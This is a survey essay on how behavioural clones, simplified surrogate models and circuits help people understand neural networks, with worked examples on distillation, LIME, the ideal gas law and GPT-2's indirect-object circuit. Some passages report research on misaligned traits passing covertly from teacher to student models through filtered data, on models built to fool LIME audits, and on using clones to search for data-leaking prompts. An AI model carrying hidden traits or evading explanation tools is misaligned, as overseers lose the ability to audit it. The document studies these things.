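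Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that models of the brain have become better at prediction but worse at providing understanding. Neuroscientists used to describe a neuron in the visual system with a simple, mostly linear formula. The formula made it clear that more light in the region that excites the neuron would produce a stronger response. Artificial networks now predict the responses of visual and motor neurons far more accurately because they can approximate almost any function. But the function a network learns is spread across its weights, and the scientist never sees it written out.

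Chirimuuta applies the claim only to models of what neurons compute, not to every use of machine learning in neuroscience. She also follows de Regt in holding that intelligibility depends on scientists' skills, which can change. The trade-off is better seen as a common tendency than a law. In the frog example, the simple model reproduced the cycle as well as the detailed one.

### Training a student on a teacher's outputs

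The usual way to make a behavioural clone of a network is *distillation*, in which a new network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. An image classifier might give a photograph a 90% probability of being a cat, 9% of being a dog and 1% of being a lorry. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the gap between its probabilities and the teacher's, which engineers often measure as

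$$\sum_k p_T(k)\,\log\frac{p_T(k)}{p_S(k)}$$

where $p_T(k)$ and $p_S(k)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to label $k$. The sum is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Companies mostly use distillation to obtain a smaller model that does the same job at lower cost.

A student network can perform its task well and still be a poor copy of its teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how closely students matched their teachers. Large differences often remained, even when the student had the same design as the teacher and could in principle have matched it perfectly. The main obstacle was that training failed to find the weights that would have produced a match. Students could reach the teacher's weights if they started close to them, but got stuck if they started far away. A closer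 match also did not always make a student better at classifying new images.

These were image classifiers from 2021, and the gap may be much larger or smaller for today's language models. But accuracy is still different from fidelity. Two classifiers that are each right about 90% of images can disagree about up to 20% of them if they make their mistakes on different images. Anyone who uses a student to study its teacher should measure how often the two agree, and particularly how often they make the same mistakes.

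Even a student that matches its teacher may not have learned the principle behind the data. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment in which that principle was known. Keyon Vafa and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate tens of millions of planetary orbits, then trained a network to predict where the planets would go next, in effect cloning the simulation's behaviour. The network's predictions were very accurate. But when they trained it further to report the forces on the planets, its answers were nonsensical, and the law of gravity implied by those answers changed depending on which part of the data they examined. The network seems to have learned a collection of rules of thumb. This result depends on how the further training drew out the forces, so it doesn't directly show how the network makes its predictions, but it is strong evidence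 against assuming that the network had learned Newton's law.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A clone can also pick up more from its teacher than its training data appears to contain. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this *subliminal learning*. In one experiment, they instructed a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

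Harmful traits could spread the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher to write insecure computer code, which also made it give malicious answers to ordinary questions. They filtered its number lists to exclude numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student that learned from these lists gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 10% of the time, while students that learned from an ordinary teacher's lists did so less than 1% of the time.

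The effect depended on the student and teacher sharing a base model, the network each started from before further training. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not pass the trait to a student built on Qwen2.5, a model from a different company.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and further training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. For an input $x$, the teacher's output changes by roughly $J_x\Delta$, where $J_x$ is a table showing how sensitive each output is to each weight. If the student now takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction $J_x^{\top}J_x\Delta$. We can check whether this agrees with the teacher's change by multiplying the two together:

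$$\Delta^{\top} J_x^{\top} J_x \Delta = \lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the two networks start with different weights, their tables differ and the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation covers only one small step, and does not show that the student ends up with all of the teacher's traits.

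Two students could therefore produce equally good lists of numbers while only one has the teacher's preference for owls, and we couldn't tell which from the quality of their lists. Researchers who want a clone to resemble the original in untested ways have a reason to build it from the same base model, if they can get it. They also have a reason not to assume a clone is harmless because its training data looked harmless.

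### Centaur and the people it imitates

Centaur is a language model that imitates participants in psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 experiments, written out as text. Training left the original weights fixed and adjusted only added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Centaur is a harder case than Ptolemy's circles because it predicts so many different things.

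Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants for testing. On average, Centaur gave these participants' choices a probability equivalent to about 64%, compared with 57% for established models from psychology and 56% for Llama without the extra training. It beat the psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. It also did well on tasks that differed from its training data. For example, it was trained on a decision task about spaceships and could predict people's choices in a version about magic carpets. Its uncertainty about a choice helped to predict how long people took to make it, and its activations predicted brain scans better than Llama's did.

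Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, object that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like a person. For example, someone might choose repeatedly between two slot machines, one that pays out 80% of the time and one that pays out 20% of the time, with the odds swapping after 50 turns. People tend to stay with one machine for a while, so a program that always predicts they will repeat their last choice will be right on most turns, but if it played by itself, it would never switch machines.

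When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play this game using its own previous choices, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Llama was worse at predicting the next choice but adapted more convincingly. The researchers scored predictions on this task against choices made by a simple learning model, not people, so these scores are weak evidence of how well Centaur predicts people. The failure to switch is still a problem, because people and animals do switch after several turns.

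The other two tests used human data. In the *horizon task*, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Centaur's training data included this task, but its choices did not show the effect. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do, by continuing to apply old rules and by failing to keep applying the current one.

Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself, and reached a more favourable conclusion. On the horizon task, it earned an average of 54.1 points against 52.8 for people, and it explored uncertain options to a similar extent. Both teams could be right, because Binz and colleagues compared total scores and fitted measures of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how the share of good choices changed with the number of turns left. Players can earn similar totals with different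 patterns of play, so Centaur seems to match people on some statistics of this task and not others.

The comparison with psychological models was also uneven. Namazova and colleagues point out that researchers normally fit such models to each person, but this comparison used one set of parameters for everyone. Centaur, meanwhile, had access to each participant's earlier choices when predicting the next one.

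*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises a separate objection, disputing that reproducing people's behaviour indicates that a model's workings resemble human cognition. The brain scans are only weak evidence of such a resemblance. They show that Centaur's activations contain information related to brain activity, but two systems can contain the same information and use it differently.

The best defence of Centaur is that it can help researchers find explanations, even though it isn't one itself. In an example from Binz and colleagues, people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of varying reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula. On a measure that rewards accuracy and penalises complexity,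 where lower is better, the formula scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In all of these, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. So they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. The new formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and a person can read it. This conflicts with Chirimuuta's trade-off, at least for this one task. The result doesn't depend on whether Centaur thinks like a human, because the researchers tested the formula on human choices. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a theory of cognition as the next step.

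### Cheap experiments

Centaur's makers also suggest using it to try out experiments before recruiting participants, for instance to find the design that gives the largest effect. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes simulating particular kinds of participant, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits. This is riskier because it requires a model to generate behaviour by itself, where Centaur did worst, and because Binz and colleagues say that their data largely neglects differences between individuals.

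A clone can be useful in this way without explaining anything. Namazova and colleagues compare the ideal simulated participant to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski (2015), in *External representations and scientific understanding*, argue that people can gain new understanding of the world by manipulating a surrogate for it. With a behavioural clone, this seems to depend on checking that what they find in the clone also holds in the original.

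Checking a clone's results on the original model can settle some claims but not others. Suppose a safety team wants to know whether any prompt will make a large model reveal private data. They could try a million prompts on a small clone, then run the hundred most successful ones on the large model. If one of them works there, the answer is yes, regardless of how the clone was built or whether it has the same mechanism. If no prompt works on the clone, one might still work on the large model. The team would still have to search the large model, and could use the clone only to decide where to start.

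## Simplified surrogate models and useful falsehoods

A behavioural clone may be as hard to understand as the network it copies. A surrogate model, such as a short list of rules, matches the network less closely, but people can read it. It is nearly always false as a description of how the network works. But scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false, so a surrogate's falsity alone doesn't settle whether it can help anyone understand the network.

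### Fitting a surrogate

A *global* surrogate imitates the original over its whole range of inputs. Researchers can build one as a decision tree by running the network on many inputs, recording its outputs, and training the tree on those outputs instead of the correct answers. The training procedure searches for the yes-or-no question that best separates the inputs by output, such as "Is the patient over 50?". It splits the inputs into two groups by their answers, then repeats the process within each group until the outputs in each group are nearly uniform or the tree reaches a size limit.

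In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez describes a decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest for predicting type 2 diabetes. A random forest combines the votes of many trees and is too complicated to read. The extracted tree was less accurate than the forest, but people answered questions about high-risk groups better with it than with a list of rules. Trees are also unstable, because a small change in the data can alter a question near the top and, with it, everything below.

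A *local* surrogate imitates the original only around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works this way. To explain why a network refused a loan, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with a different income or a different debt, and runs the network on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to the network's outputs, and the copies most like the original application count most. Formally, it chooses

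$$\hat g=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $x$ is the original application and each $z$ is an altered copy. The network's probability of refusal is $f(z)$, and the surrogate's estimate of it is $g(z)$. The closer $z$ is to $x$, the larger $\pi_x(z)$ is. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, is a penalty for complexity, such as using many features, and $G$ is the set of weighted sums that LIME may choose from.

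A weighted sum can equal 1.2, which is not a valid probability. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) considers two solutions. Researchers can fit the sum to the scores from which the network calculates its probabilities, but then the weights describe changes in those scores, not in the probabilities. Or they can squeeze the sum between 0 and 1, but then a feature's effect on the output is no longer proportional to its weight.

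### A rule that matches 95% of decisions

Suppose a bank's network decides 1,000 loan applications. It refuses employees whose debts exceed half their yearly income, and self-employed people whose debts exceed a tenth of it. The bank doesn't know this and fits a surrogate whose only rule is to refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their yearly income.

| Applicants | Debts as a share of income | Number | Network | Surrogate |
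|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | up to 10% | 200 | approves | approves |
| Employees | 10% to 50% | 500 | approves | approves |
| Employees | over 50% | 220 | refuses | refuses |
| Self-employed | up to 10% | 10 | approves | approves |
| Self-employed | 10% to 50% | 50 | refuses | approves |
| Self-employed | over 50% | 20 | refuses | refuses |

The surrogate matches the network on 950 of 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 95%. All 50 disagreements involve self-employed applicants, and the surrogate matches the network on only 30 of the 80 people in that group.

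The rule gives correct answers to many questions about employees. An employee with debts at 60% of their income can learn from it why the network refused them, and that they would have got the loan with debts at 40%. But the rule wrongly predicts that a self-employed person with debts at 40% will get a loan. It also implies that employment status makes no difference, although the network would have refused an employee with debts at 30% if they had been self-employed.

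The fidelity score doesn't show when a surrogate matches the network's decision but is wrong about what would change it. For example, the surrogate and the network both refuse a self-employed person with debts at 60% of their income, so this case counts towards the 95%. But if the person follows the surrogate's rule and reduces their debts to 40%, the network will still refuse them.

LIME can reveal what the one-rule surrogate missed. Suppose we use it to explain why the network refused a self-employed person with debts at 40%, using six copies of the application: debts at 35%, 40% and 45%, each with the applicant as an employee and as self-employed. The network approves all three employees and refuses all three self-employed people, so the best-fitting sum gives employment status all the weight and debts none. However, this person could have got the loan by reducing their debts to 5%. LIME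 gives debts no weight because none of the copies had debts that low.

### Idealisation, approximation and error

An *idealisation* is a deliberate falsehood in a model that helps people grasp what matters in its target. The usual example is the ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT$$

which relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$, amount $n$ and temperature $T$ of a gas, with $R$ a constant. The model behind it treats molecules as taking up no space and exerting no forces on one another. Real molecules do both, and the van der Waals equation makes corrections for this:

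$$P = \frac{nRT}{V-nb} - \frac{an^2}{V^2}$$

Here $b$ reflects the space that the molecules take up and $a$ the attraction between them. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that both are zero. This is harmless for one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, where the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 0.998 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 0.994 bar. In a 0.25-litre container the error is serious, because the ideal gas law gives 100 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 62 bar.

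The statement that the pressure in the large container is about 1 bar is an *approximation*. It is close to the truth and implies nothing about what the molecules are like, whereas the idealisation describes a gas that doesn't exist. A plain error is a falsehood that nobody intended, such as a pressure read from the wrong gauge.

A deliberate falsehood may still do harm. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites a nitrogen pollution model that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the assumption was later dropped.

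### Whether understanding has to be true

Philosophers disagree about how false a model can be and still provide understanding. Catherine Elgin calls idealisations "felicitous falsehoods" and thinks they need only be true enough for the purpose at hand. Angela Potochnik goes further and argues that a model may have to misrepresent factors that affect the outcome.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes one of Potochnik's examples. Vampire bats need to feed every night, and a bat that has found blood will often share it with one that hasn't. To explain how this habit could evolve, biologists model it as a repeated game between two bats, in which bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real populations are finite and reproduce sexually, and both facts affect which traits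 spread. Potochnik thinks biologists have to leave these influences out because they would hide the effect of returning favours.

*Factivists* hold that understanding must consist of truths, while quasi-factivists, such as Khalifa, hold that it must consist mostly of truths. Jonathan Kvanvig, also a quasi-factivist, says that idealised models offer understanding only "in an honorific sense" (quoted by Páez).

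Strevens shows how someone can insist on truth and still accept the ideal gas law. He allows an idealisation to distort only what makes no difference to the result. In the 25-litre container, the size of the molecules and the forces between them change the pressure by less than half a percent. Setting both to zero correctly indicates that they don't matter there, which a more accurate equation would obscure. He would find it harder to accept the bat model as an explanation of why sharing spread in real populations if population size and sexual reproduction made a difference.

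The two sides are closer than they seem if we look at what people conclude from these models. The bat model assumes infinitely many bats, but people conclude from it only that returning favours can be beneficial in the long run. A factivist can call this understanding if the conclusion is true. Elgin and Potochnik could reply that nobody would have reached it without the false model. They may be right, but we can still require the conclusion to be true. In the loan example, applicants can rely on a surrogate that doesn't describe the network's arithmetic, as long as lower debts would in fact have changed the decision.

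### The charge of rationalisation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong", and that people should stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. If a readable surrogate matched the bank's network on every application, the bank could use the surrogate and discard the network. So a surrogate worth having alongside the network must give a different answer from it on some applications. Babic and colleagues, writing about medicine, add that explanations produced afterwards need not give the real reasons for a decision, and they call the result "ersatz understanding".

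Fleisher sets out what he considers the best version of this objection:

1. A surrogate carries out a different computation from the original.
2. A surrogate sometimes gives different outputs from the original.
3. If a surrogate differs from the original in both ways, it probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. So surrogates don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

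He accepts the first two premises. LIME calculates a weighted sum while the network does something far more complicated, and their outputs don't always match. But he rejects the third, because the ideal gas law also misdescribes how gases work and gives inaccurate predictions in some conditions, yet students who learn it understand gases better than before.

To complete the argument, Fleisher has to show that surrogates are false in the same useful way as the gas law. He points out that people could work through a LIME surrogate with pen and paper. LIME marks some features as unimportant by giving them a weight of zero, just as the gas law marks the forces between molecules as unimportant. LIME considers only small changes to the input, so it directs attention to changes an applicant might realistically make, much as the bat model directs attention to returned favours.

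In their best-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't. LIME showed that the classifier relied on the snow. A person can therefore learn something true and useful about the classifier from a surrogate that works quite differently inside.

Fleisher grants that a mistake can also make a model simpler, so simplicity is evidence of a good idealisation only when the surrogate predicts well too. He also grants that different methods often disagree about which features mattered, and that successful uses may be rare so far.

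His reply refutes the claim that surrogates can't provide understanding because they are wrong somewhere, but it doesn't show that any particular surrogate does. The bank's one-rule surrogate is simple, has high fidelity and focuses on something applicants can change, but it wrongly marks employment status as unimportant. Physicists can calculate how much the forces between molecules affect the pressure. The bank would have to make a similar check before trusting that what its surrogate leaves out is unimportant.

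Fleisher answers doubts about surrogates' accuracy by saying that scientists are in the same position with bats and the climate, which they can understand only through models. The bank is in a better position because it can change the employment status on an application, run the network again and see whether the output changes.

Rudin also has a practical argument, which holds even if surrogates are useful. She thinks readable models are often as accurate as black boxes, in which case nobody needs the black box. Páez describes a study by Jung and colleagues of 165,000 decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. A simple rule that used only the defendant's age and any previous failure to appear in court did as well as random forests that used 64 features. A court that used this rule directly would know exactly how the rule reached each recommendation. This is a good reason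 to look for a readable model first, but tasks such as translation and image recognition may not have one that performs well enough.

### Separating idealisation from deception

Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood isn't the problem, but says that he doesn't test whether methods such as LIME succeed as idealisations. She proposes four conditions:

- The explanation has a purpose that suits the situation, such as helping an applicant get a loan next time.
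- The kind of idealisation suits this purpose, and there is a good justification for using it.
- The surrogate passes a test that reflects the aims of that kind of idealisation.
- The people who receive the explanation know its purpose and its limits.

As a working assumption, Sullivan takes surrogates to be idealisations of Strevens's kind, which may distort only what makes no difference. She then considers how to test this. The *map* test requires the surrogate $e$ to match the original model $b$ on every input:

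$$\forall x \quad b(x)=e(x)$$

The *elimination* test requires the original model to give the same decision after we remove the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. The *prob* test relaxes either of these, so the surrogate only has to pass with a probability above some threshold.

The bank's surrogate fails the map test because of the 50 disagreements, but passes the relaxed version if the threshold is 90%. The elimination test requires removing employment status, but the network expects a value for every feature, so we switch each applicant's status instead and run the network again. The decision changes for the 500 employees with debts between 10% and 50% of their income, and for the 50 self-employed people in the same range. The surrogate therefore fails this test for 550 of the 1,000 applicants, despite its 95% fidelity.

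Even the elimination test doesn't cover every purpose. The case of the self-employed person with debts at 60% passes it, since the network refuses them whatever their employment status, but the surrogate still leads to bad advice about reducing their debts to 40%. Checking advice about how to change a decision requires testing the recommended change itself. Sullivan thinks the relaxed tests may be good enough for finding faults in a model, but not for learning the actual reason for a decision.

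LIME doesn't do well by these standards. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method of this type only approached 85% agreement with the original, and LIME often scored lower. Other researchers have built models whose most important feature LIME fails to detect. They exploited LIME's use of altered copies that often look unlike real cases, which lets a model discriminate on real applications but not on the copies. Sullivan concludes that LIME and similar methods are prone to failing as idealisations. A further difficulty is that most loan applicants don't know where a surrogate is false, whereas people who use the gas law usually know where it is.

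Páez doubts that simple surrogates of a whole model are idealisations in either of the usual senses. Scientists make *Galilean* idealisations because a full calculation is too hard, and they hope to put the detail back later. If we put all the detail back into a surrogate, we would get back the original model, which we couldn't understand to begin with. *Aristotelian* idealisations, which include Strevens's, keep only the factors that truly make a difference. But the procedures for building surrogates can produce many that are equally accurate and use different features, and Páez thinks no known truth would single one out.

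Páez concludes that the value of these surrogates is practical. They give people an objectual understanding of a system, meaning a grasp of how its parts relate. This understanding doesn't have to be true throughout. People show it by using the system successfully and by reasoning correctly about what would happen if an input were different. Páez says that a surrogate must match the original reasonably well and that its makers must test it on users. Researchers often neglect such tests. In a survey of 117 papers that evaluated another type of explanation, only 36 papers included user studies.

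Páez is right that we can't use accuracy to choose between equally accurate surrogates, but we can sometimes use other evidence. Suppose a rule based on applicants' postcodes also matched 95% of the bank's decisions. We could change the postcodes and run the network again to see whether they affect its decisions. Páez's own standard is that a surrogate should support correct reasoning about what would happen, and a surrogate must be right about a good deal to meet it.

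### Understanding the world through a network

In the diabetes tree that Páez describes, patients with lower cholesterol who also use less tobacco may move from the high-risk class to the low-risk one. The tree is a surrogate for a random forest, so this is a claim about how the forest classifies patients. Those changes wouldn't necessarily make anyone less likely to develop diabetes. A surrogate represents another model, which in turn represents something in the world, so someone who understands the surrogate may still not understand the disease.

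Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that scientists can learn about the world from a network without knowing much about its inner workings. *Link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, limits what they can learn. Her first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model, in which two types of counter sit on a board. A counter moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type, and the board ends up segregated. It makes no difference whether the model is run on a computer or with coins on a checkerboard. At first the model gave only a how-possibly explanation of segregation in cities. It began to explain real segregation years later, when researchers found some evidence that people do move for such reasons.

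Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs, and doctors already have plenty of evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. Another, called deep patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 conditions. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups. This suggests that it relied on which tests doctors had ordered as well as on signs of disease. The third network guessed from dating-site photographs whether people were gay or straight. It scored 91% for men when it had five pictures of each person, and its makers presented this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But many of the features it used reflected grooming and how people pose for such pictures. Sullivan says that we can learn a lot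 about the phenomenon from the first network, less from the second and very little from the third. Since all three are about equally opaque, she infers that opacity doesn't explain the difference.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept that networks may give people some objectual understanding of a subject, but they object that explanatory understanding, or understanding why something happens, requires something close to the actual explanation. A network that predicts well for unknown reasons may be relying on a coincidence in its data, and the real causes of what it predicts may be quite different.

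Sullivan's third example supports their objection. She could tell that the link to hormones was weak partly because she knew which features the network used, and that is knowledge about the network. Sullivan does accept that scientists need a high-level idea of how a model works, and she is right that they don't need to follow every weight. But they can hardly look for the right evidence about the world without knowing what the network responds to.

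Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan overstates how much these networks explain and that her comparison with Schelling's model is misleading. According to Jensen, networks discover dependencies in data, but scientists don't know the causal mechanisms behind those dependencies. She calls this *mechanism uncertainty*. She regards networks as phenomenological models, which are well supported by observations but, like Ptolemy's circles, do not establish the mechanism.

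This describes deep patient better than Sullivan's account does. Schelling started with a mechanism and needed evidence that it operates in real cities, whereas deep patient's developers had a great deal of evidence but no mechanism. More records of the same kind might make the predictions more reliable but wouldn't show why patients fall ill.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, ask whether better explanations of the network could close this gap. They describe a chain of approximations:

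$$f \longleftarrow h^* \longleftarrow g^*$$

Here $f$ is the function that describes the phenomenon, $h^*$ is a network trained to approximate $f$, and $g^*$ is an explanation of the network. Scientists check that the network is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happens, and that the explanation is faithful by comparing it with the network. Oh and Jin argue that even if both passed perfectly, scientists would not be justified in drawing conclusions about how the phenomenon works, because neither check involves examining its mechanism.

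Suppose a network predicts storms perfectly from barometer readings, and a perfectly faithful explanation shows that it predicts a storm whenever the needle falls. In a world with the same weather records, but where falling needles cause storms, researchers could train the same network and extract the same explanation. So we can't tell from the network or the explanation which of the two worlds we live in. We would have to push a needle down by hand and see whether a storm follows.

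Oh and Jin's argument also applies to detailed accounts of a network's internal workings, since these too describe the network. They accept that a faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the world, but only if scientists can connect it with existing theory, evidence from systems they already understand or a possible experiment. Otherwise scientists can't tell whether a feature matters to the phenomenon or is merely a quirk of the training data.

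The same is true of the bank. Suppose it discovers that its network refuses self-employed people with moderate debts. That would correctly explain the refusals, but it wouldn't show that such people are less likely to repay a loan. The network might have learned to imitate loan officers who distrusted them. To find out, the bank would need repayment records for such people, which exist only if some lender has given them loans.

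## Circuits that reproduce part of a network's behaviour

A circuit consists of parts of the original network with their original weights, whereas a surrogate model fitted to the network may use rules that don't exist in it. But the parts researchers keep in a circuit may not be the ones that normally produce the behaviour, and they may work differently without the rest of the network.

### Finding a circuit

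*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) looked for the circuit that the language model GPT-2 small uses to predict a sentence's indirect object, the person who receives something. For example, the next word after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

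The search starts with a task and a way to score the model on it. A language model gives every possible next word a number called a *logit*, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and subtracted the logit for the wrong name from the logit for the right one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

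Researchers then replace signals inside the network and see how much of the logit difference survives. They have three main kinds of replacement to choose from:

- Zeros are the simplest, but a component may never normally produce a zero, and later components may depend on its usual level.
- An average over many prompts keeps the usual level and removes whatever varies from prompt to prompt.
- Activations from another prompt are realistic values, but they carry information about that other prompt.

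Switching heads off by replacing their outputs with zeros gave noisy results, so Wang and colleagues replaced them with averages instead. They took the averages from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". The averages therefore preserved information about the grammar but not about which name appeared twice.

The team worked backwards from the output to find the important heads. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced what one head sent directly to the output with what it sent for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head was important. They then used the same method to find the heads that influenced the important ones, continuing back towards the input.

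The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others use this information to steer the attention of a final group away from "John", and the final group copies the name it still attends to, which is "Mary". To test the copying separately, the team simulated a head from the final group attending to a name. That name was among the head's five highest-ranked words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

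### Scoring a circuit

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when researchers replace every head outside the circuit $C$, and $F(M)$ the average for the whole model. The *circuit faithfulness score* is the gap between them:

$$|F(M)-F(C)|$$

The gap for this circuit was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Despite its name, the score measures only fidelity. It compares outputs on one set of sentences, and a circuit can score well while missing much of what the model does.

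Suppose a network has two separate routes to the right answer and succeeds if either of them works. A circuit that contains only one route will match the network perfectly. If we remove that route from both, however, the circuit fails and the network carries on. *Completeness* tests for this. For every set of parts $K$ in the circuit, removing $K$ should affect the circuit and the model equally, so that

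$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

stays small. *Minimality* guards against including parts that do nothing. For each part $v$, there has to be some set $K$ of other parts for which

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large, meaning that $v$ makes a difference once $K$ has gone.

When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads in GPT-2 small that normally copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A researcher who removes heads to find out how a network produces a behaviour may therefore find backup heads instead of the ones the network normally uses.

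The team's circuit includes eight backup heads. It passed the completeness test when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ most, they found a difference of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads. It had a better circuit faithfulness score, with a gap of only 0.1, but removing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

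The team also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model finds the answer by discounting the name that appears twice, it should struggle when both names appear twice. When they inserted a sentence saying that Mary had a good day, the model wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence was about John. This is better evidence about the mechanism than the 87%, because the prediction depended on the circuit's proposed steps and could easily have failed. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit. Their account also covers only the attention heads. They left the blocks of neurons between the heads in place throughout, although the model cannot do the task if all of those after the first layer are removed.

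### Curve detectors written by hand

Researchers can also test an explanation by building a mechanism from it and checking whether the result behaves like the original. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their explanation of InceptionV1's curve detectors this way. They built a hand-set version of the detectors with a short program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons.

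The hand-written neurons closely matched the natural ones on synthetic curves of various sizes and orientations. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, writes in *200 COP in MI* that putting the hand-written neurons into InceptionV1 mostly recovered its original performance. He gives no figure and lists how much performance such detectors can recover as an open problem. The evidence for a match is therefore stronger for synthetic curves than for classifying photographs.

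Before the rebuild there was already a good deal of evidence that these neurons detect curves. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments, the last of which is the hand-written circuit. One of the others is that the images researchers generate to activate one of the neurons as strongly as possible contain curves. Another is that when someone slowly rotates a photograph that activates one detector, that detector stops responding and the detector for the next orientation starts. The rebuild adds a test of whether the account leaves out anything essential, since the hand-written neurons would not have worked if it had. Nobody has explained the many small weights that also feed InceptionV1's curve detectors, but the rebuilt detectors work without such an explanation. Olah and colleagues accept that the natural neurons might occasionally respond to something other than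 curves, which a comparison on curves would not reveal.

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), the philosopher Marcin Rabiza calls this kind of test *recomposition* and takes the close match to show that the account accurately reflects how the original circuit is organised. The match alone can't show this, because someone who knew only the outputs of the two-neuron absolute-value network could write the one-neuron network by hand and match them perfectly. The curve rebuild is better evidence because the team based its design on InceptionV1's weights, which are evidence of how the network is organised. The rebuild adds evidence that this organisation is enough to detect curves.

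### Adding on a clock face

Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because the hours start again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add in this way, and worked out the whole algorithm that the networks had learned. Their networks added modulo 113, but a 12-hour clock shows how the algorithm works:

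1. The network places each number on a circle, with 30° for each hour. So 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. It represents each angle by two coordinates, a cosine and a sine.
2. It multiplies and adds these coordinates to obtain the coordinates of the combined angle, using the school formulas

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

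3. It scores every possible answer by how close its angle is to the combined angle. Here the combined angle is 390°, which is the same as 30°, so 1 o'clock gets the top score of 1. Its neighbours, 12 and 2, each get 0.87.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a network could instead have added lengths along a line, like a slide rule. On a circle, the numbers wrap round without an extra step. The network also uses several circles at once, each with the numbers spaced differently.

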